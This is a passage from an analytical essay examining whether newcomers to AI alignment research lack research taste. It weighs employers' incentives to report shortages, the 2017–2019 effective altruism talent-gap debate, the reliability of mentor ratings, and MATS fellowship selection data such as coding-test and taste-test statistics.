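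A hiring manager might have a reason to report a shortage if she had to explain a vacancy or a rejection. If a post has been empty for six months, it is more comfortable to tell a board or a funder that nobody suitable applied than to admit that the salary was too low or the hiring round was badly run. Rejecting 50 good applicants for one place is also easier if they all seem to lack something. A lack of taste is an especially convenient explanation, because a rejected applicant can't easily prove that she has taste. However, some of MATS's interviewees blamed their own organisations, citing a shortage of supervisors or limits on headcount. Those admissions deserve more trust than complaints about applicants, because they make the speaker's organisation look worse.

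Finally, a reported shortage can support a request for money. MATS interviewed employers about what training newcomers need, recommended formats for that training, and ended its report by asking for donations to its summer 2026 programme. It also said fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. MATS thanks three funders for supporting it, but doesn't say whether they were among the funders it interviewed. If donors come to believe that newcomers lack taste and that fellowships can develop it, MATS is an obvious organisation to support.

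Not everything in the report helps MATS, though. Its main finding, the shortage of senior supervisors, is a poor argument for training more juniors. The complaint that three-month projects are too short also counts against MATS's own ten-week fellowship. Both findings could support requests for larger grants, either for longer fellowships or for training future mentors. But almost any finding about training could support some grant request, so this tells us little about whether these findings are true.

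A motive to report a shortage makes the report weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. In the earlier example, a manager's report of a gap in taste raised the probability of a gap from 50% to 56%. If self-interest raised her chance of reporting an imaginary gap from 70% to 80%, her report would raise that probability to 53% instead. If she would report a gap 90% of the time whether or not it existed, the probability would stay at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if she were less likely to report a real gap than an imaginary one, and none of these motives would cause that.

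### A missing skill or a missing supervisor

The shortage of senior staff could explain some of the complaints about newcomers, even if organisations gain nothing from making them. Overstretched organisations typically hire experienced researchers who can set their own research agendas, a standard almost any newcomer would fail. So when such an organisation says that newcomers lack independence, it is partly describing how little help it can offer them.

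Newcomers can seem less capable simply because mentors are busier, and the effect could be large. Suppose newcomers need between zero and five hours of supervision a week, with their needs spread evenly over that range, and a senior researcher has eight hours a week to give. If she supervises two people, each can have four hours, and only 20% of newcomers need more than that. If she supervises eight, each gets one hour, and 80% need more.

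An interviewer could separate the two explanations by asking how many hours of help the last few juniors needed and how many were available. Most employers would agree that juniors who needed ten hours a week after a year in the job lacked independence, but if they needed two and got none, the problem was a lack of supervision. MATS doesn't report such figures. Comparing the same fellow's work under a busy mentor and a less busy one would also help, though the fellow could look more independent under one of them because that mentor was better, not because they had more time.

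The distinction matters most to someone deciding what to fund. Teaching newcomers to scope projects would address a missing skill, while training research managers, or paying senior staff to spend more time mentoring, would address missing supervision. It matters less to a newcomer, because needing little help makes her easier to hire either way. But she may have trouble learning to work independently if nobody will supervise her first projects. Cappelli described the same problem in the wider economy, where employers want experience that beginners can't get until somebody hires them.

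A lack of supervision can't explain every case of poor research taste, since someone with plenty of help can still keep proposing experiments that wouldn't answer any important question. Employers also have some control over the shortage of supervisors, because they decide how their senior researchers divide their time between mentoring and their own projects. MATS reports that money alone doesn't solve the problem, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. That is plausible in the short run, but an organisation that never trains junior researchers will keep running out of senior ones.

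### The dispute over talent gaps

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had a similar argument between about 2017 and 2019. It grew out of 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Many people in the movement had planned to earn money and donate it, but the article argued that the best organisations were often shorter of people than of money.

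Two surveys of the movement's leaders seemed to confirm this. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) covered 38 people, including staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment. The respondents estimated how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The averages were $1.2 million and $7.6 million, though one extreme answer accounted for about half of the senior average.

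The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents, about two thirds of those invited. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 and their shortage of funding at 1.5. 80,000 Hours wrote that the similarity to the 2017 results gave it more confidence in them. But both surveys took place mostly at the same annual leaders' forum, and in 2018 80,000 Hours also emailed the previous year's participants to fill gaps. Similar answers from many of the same people don't show that those people were right. Three respondents each year worked for 80,000 Hours.

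In February 2019 a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, about looking for work in effective altruism (EA). The applicant had applied for 20 positions, mostly in research, operations and grantmaking, and received no offers. Fifteen applications were rejected, three were never finished, one got no reply, and one was for a job that the employer decided not to fill. Together they took the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, had published eight peer-reviewed papers, and knew several similar people who had each made at least five applications without success. A commenter who had spent about 100 hours on applications got into a research programme that had rejected the applicant.

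The leaders and the applicant could both have been right, because the surveys didn't measure how much organisations wanted another applicant. Suppose a researcher is worth $1 million to an organisation over three years, and the runner-up for her job would have been worth $900,000. If she had been unavailable, the organisation would have lost only $100,000. A leader who answered $1 million may have believed there was no good runner-up, or may have given the value of the whole job without thinking about a replacement, and the surveys don't show which. 80,000 Hours admitted that many people had probably answered quickly, and that some had answered one of the harder questions the wrong way round. It also warned in 2017 that the figures overstated the value of new hires, because the organisations had already selected and partly trained their recent hires.

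80,000 Hours had started to correct its message before the applicant's post appeared. In November 2018, its article *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* accepted part of the blame for the confusion and explained that fields lack people with specific skills, not talented people in general. A need may be so specific that most people can't meet it. A typical hiring round accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an organisation keen enough to accept three times as many would still reject at least 70%. Some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were now attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its older articles warning that they could mislead people who hadn't read the correction. An organisation that cared only about attracting readers to its career advice would have had little reason to make these corrections.

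The correction doesn't fit the surveys perfectly. In 2018, leaders said that their hiring decisions depended mostly on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and they showed less interest in specific skills. In 2017 the most requested quality, with 41 votes, was a combination of good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important, which sounds a lot like research taste. 80,000 Hours called such descriptions "frustratingly vague" and compared them to asking for really smart people. The nearest option in 2018, "the hustle" to work out what matters most and set priorities, came sixth with 25 votes. The new wording could easily explain the drop, though leaders may also have changed their minds.

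By contrast, votes for operations work, such as running offices and hiring rounds, rose from 23 to 41. Most leaders took the survey in June 2018, three months after 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. The demand may have been real, but some leaders were probably repeating what they had read.

The dispute also showed why salaries are a poor test of shortages at nonprofits. 80,000 Hours replied that leaders who value junior hires at $250,000 or more may still not raise pay until they fill every job, because many candidates don't care much about money and a rise for one person may mean a rise for everyone. If an organisation pays ten people the same salary and has to raise everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, its wage bill goes from 10 old salaries to 12.1, so the new person adds more than twice the old salary. Flat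 pay is therefore weaker evidence against a shortage in alignment nonprofits than in the industries Cappelli studied.

When a research lead says that alignment badly needs people with taste, a newcomer should ask her how many people applied for her last vacancy, how many of them could have done the job, and what she would have done if her first choice had declined. If she had five good candidates for one post, she lacked posts, not people. If none of the applicants could have done the job, the shortage of people was real, but the post may have been too senior for any newcomer.

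### Reasons to be accurate

Managers also have a strong incentive to judge applicants well, because a bad hire hurts their organisation. MATS found that organisations with few supervisors feel they can't risk hiring mistakes, since one weak researcher can use up time that several good ones need. A manager with false beliefs about newcomers would make worse decisions and eventually suffer for them, although she would rarely find out about the good people she rejected.

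The harm a bad hire can do also encourages caution. Suppose a bad hire does an organisation four times as much harm as a good one does it good. The organisation should then hire someone only if she has more than an 80% chance of doing well. It would be right to reject ten people with a 75% chance each, even though seven or eight of them would probably have succeeded. If a hiring manager later says that these applicants "weren't ready", she is describing both their ability and how much risk her organisation will accept.

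Anonymity removes some motives for reporting a shortage. MATS didn't name its interviewees, so their answers couldn't attract applicants to a particular organisation or help it explain a vacancy to its funders. Interviewees could also admit to problems they might have hidden in public. But they could still hope to influence what MATS teaches, and because they were anonymous, they risked nothing by exaggerating.

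Mentors often have a reason to praise newcomers instead. A mentor whose fellows get good jobs gains a reputation for choosing and training them well, and so does the fellowship. One complaint MATS heard about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor could therefore write a glowing reference for each of her fellows and still tell an interviewer that newcomers in general lack taste, since a general complaint doesn't lose any of her fellows a job.

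## How well do mentors judge the people they supervise?

Even a mentor with no reason to flatter or complain can misjudge a fellow. But she watches the fellow work for weeks, so she sees things that people who read applications or grade tests can't. During a ten-week project she finds out whether the fellow notices when a surprisingly good result comes from a bug, asks for help before losing a week, and gives up an idea that isn't working, while a five-hour test leaves little time to fail at something and recover. This is probably why the employers MATS interviewed value having worked with a candidate even more than the candidate's publications.

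A mentor's accuracy depends on what she is judging. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Even experienced traders don't meet both conditions when they predict share prices.

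### Code and taste

Senior engineers are well placed to judge whether juniors accept poor AI-written code. They read a lot of code, bad structure has recognisable signs, and they find out within days or weeks whether the team can build on the code.

Research taste includes several kinds of judgement, and feedback on some arrives much sooner than on others. If a fellow expects an experiment to take three days and it takes three weeks, her mentor knows within a month that she scoped it badly. If she picks a question that the mentor considers unimportant, it may take years to learn which of them was right, and they will never find out if she drops the question on the mentor's advice. A mentor can therefore reliably observe that a fellow's plans always overrun, but the criticism that she picks the wrong questions is closer to a long-term forecast, which Kahneman and Klein trust much less.

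Sometimes the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them. A mentor could make a milder version of this mistake if she decides in the second week that a fellow lacks taste and gives him a fixed list of experiments. He completes them without ever choosing a question, and at the end of the programme he seems to need to be told what to do.

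Mentors who are good at research may still be poor judges of researchers. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and chess masters, but poor performance among personnel selectors, college admissions officers and clinical psychologists. Someone who supervises research and also picks the researchers does both kinds of work. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being expert at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

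A mentor can't tell from her own confidence which kind of judgement she is making. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. People tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. If a fellow writes clumsy proposals, hesitates in meetings and asks odd questions because she is working in a second language, her mentor may see three separate signs of poor research taste.

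Klein's research does support mentors on one point, that experts often can't explain their correct judgements. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first say how they recognised an infection. Researchers asked them about particular babies and found a range of signs. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and used them to train beginners. An interviewer could study research taste the same way, by asking mentors to describe particular moments when a fellow chose well or badly and checking whether other mentors recognise the same signs.

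### Four scores or one impression

MATS used principal component analysis to see how much mentors' four scores for a fellow (domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment) differ from one another. The first component is the weighted average of the four scores that accounts for as much of the variation between fellows as possible. Each of the other three is a weighted average, unrelated to the earlier ones, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left. Each component would account for about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated, and the first would account for 100% if every mentor gave a fellow the same score on all four.

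| Cohort | Fellows | First component | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 6% | 4% |

The first component gives the four scores almost equal weight, so it is close to a plain average. If each pair of scores has the same correlation r, its share is:

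share of the first component = (1 + 3r) / 4

A share of 60–69% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59 between any two of a fellow's scores. This is a strong relation, but with a correlation of 0.5, about a third of fellows would still have two given scores more than a standard deviation apart.

MATS concludes that mentors largely rate fellows on a single scale of quality and that "the 'halo effect' is real". In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression of someone affects the scores they give for separate skills. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that raters in one organisation couldn't judge different aspects of a person independently.

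The scores don't prove that this is happening, because there are at least two other explanations. Able people may really be good at most things, and some mentors may score more generously than others. Suppose the four skills are unrelated and no mentor is influenced by an overall impression, but differences in generosity account for half the variation in every score. Any two scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component would account for 62.5% of the variation, almost exactly what MATS found.

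Differences between raters can be that large. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, examined why supervisors' ratings varied in two datasets, covering 392 and 342 employees. Effects related to the rater accounted for more than 49% of the variation, and employees' general performance for more than 27%. The specific skill each rating was meant to measure accounted for only 1–11%.

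Choosing people on several skills at once weakens the correlations between those skills among those chosen, which makes the general-ability explanation somewhat harder to accept. In the earlier example where luck and grading errors made up half the variation in selection scores, two skills would need to correlate at about 0.68 among applicants to correlate at 0.5 among fellows. That is possible, and the correlation needed among applicants would be lower if selection depended on many other things, but halo or generosity probably explains part of the pattern.

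Mentors seem to distinguish at least two things. If they formed one overall impression and their scores varied randomly around it, the last three components would each account for roughly 10–13% of the variation, but the second accounts for over 20% in every cohort. Four scores in two pairs would produce this pattern if the correlations were about 0.7 within each pair and 0.4 between pairs. Domain skill and research execution would be a natural pair, but MATS doesn't report which scores the second component separates. MATS advises readers to ignore this component because it accounts for only 10–15% of the variation, but the figure in its own table is over 20%.

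A halo effect can make some claims about a missing skill more credible and others less. It makes a strong coder seem better at choosing questions than she is, so a mentor who calls her an "excellent engineer, poor at choosing questions" has noticed a difference that the halo effect tends to hide. That claim deserves more trust than an equally confident verdict on a fellow who did badly at everything. When a project fails, people with a general impression that the fellow is weak can blame whichever skill is currently being discussed. The fellow may have lacked engineering skill, time or luck, and still get a reputation for being poor at choosing questions.

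### Expert ratings of footballers

Raters can separate skills more clearly than MATS's mentors do. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (Sharma and Basnet, 2026) analysed ratings of 9,669 professional footballers on 28 attributes, such as sprint speed, vision and marking. The ratings came from evaluators at EA Sports, which makes football video games. The first component accounted for 40.6% of the variation, and a comparison with random data supported keeping four components, which together accounted for 77.5%.

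The 41% isn't directly comparable with MATS's 60–69%, because the first component's share tends to fall as the number of scores rises. If mentors rated 28 skills and every pair had the same correlation as now, the first component would account for about 49–60%. The gap is smaller than it looks, but the football ratings are still more varied, with an average correlation between two attributes of only 0.24, about half that for mentors' scores.

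The evaluators may have had an easier task. Outfield players specialise, and the first component mainly reflected attacking and technical skill, with weak or negative weights on defensive attributes. Sprint speed is also much easier to observe than mission alignment. But the comparison shows that experts don't always reduce a person to one overall impression, at least when they rate specific, visible skills.

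### Would another mentor agree?

Research on ordinary jobs gives an idea of how closely two supervisors agree about the same person. Jackson and colleagues report that Viswesvaran and co-authors combined 40 studies in 1996 and estimated a correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate to 0.65, using 132 samples and a method that stops the largest studies from dominating. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) also found 0.65 in 22 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly.

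If two supervisors' ratings have a correlation of 0.65, they would agree about whether someone belongs in the top or bottom half about 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.52 and 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found less agreement about managers (0.57) than about other employees (0.68), and advise against applying one average to every job. Research may be closer to management because both involve open-ended decisions, so the correlation between mentors' ratings could well be below 0.65.

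Some disagreement between supervisors is useful information. If one sees an employee with clients and another sees him organising deliveries, they can give different ratings and both be right. Jackson and colleagues argue that treating all such differences as error makes ratings look less reliable than they are. Two mentors can also agree because they make the same mistake.

MATS may already have the data to measure how much its mentors agree. When a fellow had more than one evaluation, MATS averaged the scores, but it could also have compared them. It is unclear how many fellows had more than one evaluation. MATS also counts 106 fellows for summer 2025, while its programme page gives 98.

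A newcomer who thinks her mentor has misjudged her can't assume that she knows better. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings, across 115 samples. Supervisors agree with one another much more than they agree with the people they supervise. This may be because they are better informed, or because they overlook the same parts of the employee's work.

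### Research plans and referees

Reviewers also grade the research plans that MATS fellows write during the programme. Writing a plan requires choosing a question and scoping a project, so these grades come closer to measuring research taste than any of the mentors' four scores. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that plan grades correlated with mentors' average scores at 0.23 among 72 fellows, 0.11 among 98 and 0.06 among 86, in the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026.

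MATS points out that the correlation fell with each cohort, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.25. Inconsistent scoring doesn't fully explain the low correlation. If mentors and reviewers were both as consistent as the supervisors in the 2024 update, correcting for their inconsistency would raise it only to 0.20.

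Mentors and reviewers were probably judging different things. A fellow can write an excellent plan and carry it out badly, and teams seem to have written some of the plans, which makes those grades weaker evidence about any one member. In the latest version of the grading, reviewers also considered how far a project would reduce AI risk, which has little to do with how well someone runs experiments. MATS concludes that mentors' scores are the cleaner measure, but a low correlation between two measures can't show which is better. Plan grades were almost unrelated to later publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08, although the latest fellows had had only about six months to publish.

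So a mentor's good opinion of a fellow is a very poor predictor of how reviewers will grade her plan. Anyone who wants to know whether fellows can plan research should look at their plans rather than their general ratings.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' scores out of ten for 86 fellows from winter 2026 according to who wrote the fellows' references. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation scored 0.33 points higher than the others. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning scored 0.49 points lower, and the 9 with one from another scientific or technical field scored 0.52 higher.

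Most of these differences could be due to chance. On a rough calculation, the 95% interval for safety referees runs from −0.2 to 0.8. The interval for machine-learning academics only just excludes zero, and that was one of seven comparisons. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, scores from MATS's central review explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' scores, and whether a fellow had a safety referee explained no further variation.

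This gives little support to employers who rely heavily on endorsements from people they know in the field. But the test is incomplete because the analysis records only where referees worked, not what they wrote, so it would count a detailed warning from a safety researcher the same as a glowing letter from one.

### Are fellows getting better?

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether MATS's fellows were improving. Commenting on his own post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that "the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now". Habryka replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival.

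Kidd answered that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores, had consistently increased, though he had no charts ready. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill, and asked whether MATS had ratings over time for individual mentors. Kidd said this was basically correct. More mentors did care mainly about carrying out research, and he thought that was good. He and Habryka still disagreed about what makes a good fellow.

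Habryka's explanation could account for a higher average rating even if no fellow improved. Suppose mentors who mainly want good engineers rate current fellows 8 on average, and mentors who want strategic understanding rate them 6. If the share of engineering-minded mentors rises from half to three quarters, the overall average rises from 7 to 7.5.

The MATS averages published six months later show no consistent rise that the mix of mentors could explain. The average stayed at 7.2 or 7.3 for the three cohorts that had finished by the time of the exchange. It rose to 7.5 in the next cohort, more than chance alone would usually produce, but that was too late to support what Kidd had said. However, Kidd was describing four years and these figures start in summer 2024, so ratings may have risen earlier.

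The figures have other weaknesses. MATS warns that it used different instruments in different cohorts. For summer 2024, it reports that a quarter of fellows averaged at least 8.12 and that only 22% averaged at least 8, which can't both be true. An average can also miss changes at the extremes. Someone who took part in the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered both fewer very impressive people and fewer very incompetent ones in the eighth.

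Most importantly, mentors don't share a scale. One mentor may give an 8 to a fellow who is ready to lead a project, while another gives it to a fellow who did everything they were asked. Following the same mentors from cohort to cohort, as Habryka suggested, would remove the effect of changes in the mix of mentors. If 30 mentors each had two fellows in each cohort, and scores typically varied by about one point, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise. But it couldn't show whether the fellows were better or the mentors had become more generous.

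### Standardised testimonials

Employers want mentors to give every fellow a structured evaluation, which would cover research taste, execution speed, communication and independence, among other things. MATS thinks this could "dramatically reduce hiring uncertainty".

Adding a line for taste to the present form probably wouldn't achieve that. A mentor who likes a fellow would give her an 8 for taste to match her other 8s. To be informative, a testimonial should describe what the fellow did: which questions she proposed, which of them the mentor rejected and why, how long her experiments took compared with her estimates, and how many hours of help she needed each week. Employers could then judge the evidence themselves, and the mentor would have to remember particular events before giving a score.

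Scores would also need a reference point, because an 8 is impressive from a mentor whose last ten fellows averaged 6 but a warning from one whose fellows averaged 9. Each testimonial could state how many fellows the mentor has scored and their average score. Most mentors have had too few fellows for a reliable average, so they would also need shared examples of what a 4 or an 8 looks like, and practice applying them. *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* (2024) similarly recommends, for job ratings in general, training raters on well-developed standards before worrying about agreement statistics.

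It would also help to have a second mentor score each fellow. If two mentors' scores correlate at 0.65, the average of their scores would correlate at about 0.79 with the average from another such pair. The second mentor would need to know the fellow's work well and score it before hearing what the first thinks. Comparing the two sets of scores would also test whether the taste score measures anything distinct. If it does, one mentor's taste scores should correlate more strongly with the other's taste scores than with the other's scores for execution speed.

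Mentors could be less candid in testimonials because these would affect fellows' careers. Speer and colleagues found slightly lower agreement between supervisors when organisations used the ratings for real decisions (0.60) than when only researchers saw them (0.67), though the difference comes from few samples. MATS could also ask mentors for a confidential score and check whether the scores employers see are consistently higher.

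Finally, somebody would need to compare the testimonials with how the fellows did afterwards. A mentor could predict how many hours of supervision a fellow will need each week in her first year of work, and the employer could report the actual number at the end of that year. Mentors would then get regular feedback on at least one of their judgements, but not on the applicants they turned away.

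## What do application records and work tests show about the same newcomers?

MATS's records describe newcomers without relying on a mentor's memory. They contain what each applicant submitted, how she did on tests, which streams wanted her and, for earlier cohorts, how her mentor later scored her. Most of the results show how well a score separates people the programme selected from people it didn't. MATS measures this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen selected person outscores a randomly chosen unselected one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1.

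### The composite score

The composite runs from 0 to 4. An applicant with a 3 for research skills, a 2 for technical execution and a 3 for soft skills would get 2.65. If her experience was only adjacent to the work of the streams she wanted, MATS would multiply her research grade by 0.85, and her composite would fall to about 2.43. If her experience was distant, the multiplier would be 0.60 and the composite 2.05. Distant experience would lower her composite more than a one-grade drop in technical execution would, however good her research was in its own field.

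MATS chose the weights for the five grades in its composite score by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* fitted new weights to data from 480 applicants at mentor review, to see which grades best predicted whether a stream ranked someone. The fitted weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and weighting all five grades equally did as well as the original formula. Machine-learning engineering got no weight because, among applicants with similar other grades, those with better engineering grades were slightly less likely to be ranked. Only 65 of the 480 made a ranked list, so the fitted weights are imprecise.

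MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached mentor review. The higher figure partly reflects MATS's own cutoff, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached mentor review. The other 892 applicants mostly had low composites and had no chance of being ranked.

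Even random numbers would do well by this measure. Suppose MATS had given each applicant a random number and advanced the 791 with the highest, and the streams had then ranked 147 of them without seeing the numbers. The ranked applicants would outscore all 892 who missed the cut and, on average, half of the 644 who advanced but weren't ranked, which gives an AUC of 0.79.

The 0.68 is better evidence that the composite measures something streams want. It may be too low because of range restriction, or too high if streams saw the composite before ranking. The table below, calculated from MATS's percentages, shows how the streams' interest rose with the composite.

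| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The text around these figures is unreliable. MATS writes that the bottom three fifths of applicants "essentially never" reached mentor review, but 260 of those 1,010 people did, and streams ranked 22 of them. The text also gives the top tenth a 60–70% chance of being ranked. That would mean at least 101 ranked applicants, but there were only 97 in the whole top fifth.

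The composite gives some indication of who makes a stream's list, but very little of who comes top. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the order in which 25 streams ranked their applicants. The correlations ran from −0.60 to +0.88, and MATS concluded that streams varied substantially in how closely they followed the composite. But most of the lists had ten names or fewer, so chance alone would produce about as much variation even if every stream's order had the same weak correlation of about 0.15 with the composite. The data therefore can't show which mentors disagree with it.

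### The coding test

Before summer 2026, MATS gave applicants a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who were, with the average scores their mentors gave them.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a mentor evaluation | Correlation with mentors' scores |
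|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

Better coders were clearly more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher afterwards. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding ability and mentors' scores was about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05.

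The admission figures are less impressive than they look, because reviewers could see the coding scores and probably used them. MATS also counted anyone flagged for cheating as scoring zero. If one in twenty rejected applicants had such a zero, excluding those applicants would lower an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.68. In summer 2026, when MATS used a custom version of the test, the coding score had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting which applicants at mentor review were ranked. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the coding score to the composite raised its AUC by only 0.01.

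The simplest explanation for the low correlations with mentors' scores is that the test is irrelevant to the fellowship. If a fellow writes most of her code with an AI assistant and spends her time deciding which experiment to run, her speed at solving set coding problems would make little difference to her project.

Selection could also have hidden a real relation, because weak coders needed other strengths to get in. The mission alignment scores fit this explanation. Their correlations with the coding test were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts, or about −0.25 combined (interval −0.38 to −0.11). MATS describes the correlations for individual skills as small and inconsistent, but this one was negative in all three cohorts. Fellows with low coding scores may often have got in because they cared a lot about AI safety. Strong coders in general may also care less about AI safety. MATS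 could check this by comparing coding scores with reviewers' motivation grades for applicants in the two later cohorts.

Selection could have hidden only a limited correlation between the coding test and mentors' later scores. If all the scores were normally distributed, an admission AUC of around 0.73 implies a correlation of about 0.45 between the test and the selectors' overall judgement. If that judgement had a correlation of 0.3 with mentors' scores, a correlation of zero between the test and mentors' scores among fellows would correspond to about 0.11 among applicants. If the selectors were much better judges, with a correlation of 0.7, it would correspond to about 0.26. So the test could be modestly useful for choosing among applicants, but probably not very useful.

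Mentors' scores may instead be the poor measure. Random disagreement between mentors isn't enough to explain the result. If coding skill had a true correlation of 0.3 with performance among fellows, and two mentors' scores for the same fellow correlated at 0.65, the observed correlation would still be about 0.24, well outside the interval. The mentors would have to be measuring the wrong thing, which is possible because their form has no score for coding and their general impression of a fellow affects much of what they write. The closest item, research execution, correlated at −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 with the coding test. A mentor who meets a fellow once a week and never reads her code might not notice that it's bad.

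MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight because in three cohorts it predicted admission but not performance. These data alone don't justify that recommendation. Everyone in the three cohorts got in under a process that favoured high scores, so any distortion this causes could affect all three. Similarly, eyesight probably does little to predict which airline pilots fly best, since they have all passed an eye test, but that is a poor reason to stop testing it. The MATS comparison also leaves out the people most affected by the decision, applicants with low scores who would get in only if the test were dropped.

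MATS may have other good reasons to drop the coding test. It takes applicants' time, AI systems can solve coding problems, and MATS doesn't need to prove a test useless before dropping it. To find out how useful the test is, MATS could give it to one more cohort and hide the scores from everyone involved in selection. Fellows' coding scores would then vary more, because applicants with low scores would no longer need other strengths to offset them. Selection could still favour people with experience that goes with coding skill, so hiding the scores would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

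### Tests of taste, engineering and policy writing

The research-taste test comes closest to checking the complaint Teichman reported from mentors and hiring managers. MATS reports how often streams ranked the people in each tier.

| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
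| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test predicted ranking about as well as the composite did, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.62. Combining them did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.67, because the two scores were almost unrelated. The improvement over the composite alone could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 0.10. Streams had chosen to use this test, so some presumably ranked people for doing well on it. The AUC measures how closely the streams' choices followed the test, not whether high scorers become better researchers.

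MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts, and MATS proposed cutting one part to save applicants' time. That would make the scores less consistent. If both parts measure the same thing equally well, two versions of the whole test would correlate at about 0.78, and two versions of one part at 0.64. But even a consistent test can measure the wrong thing, since applicants might score well on both parts because they write fluently or know how alignment researchers discuss projects.

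None of these results can show whether newcomers lack taste, because the AUC and the correlation only compare the 393 applicants with one another. If every applicant's judgement improved enough to add 20 points to her score, both figures would stay the same.

The tiers sound more like a fixed standard. Leaving out the flagged applicants, 228 of 369 people, or 62%, met or exceeded expectations. The result might also hold roughly for the wider pool of empirical applicants, because selection on the composite would hardly have changed the average level of taste. This would be evidence against the claim that newcomers as a group lack taste, unless the grader's expectations reflect what applicants usually write, in which case most applicants would meet them by design. To set a standard based on what the work requires, MATS could give the test to researchers who already choose their own projects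 successfully and mix their answers in with the applicants'. If the researchers did no better, the test would be measuring something the work doesn't need.

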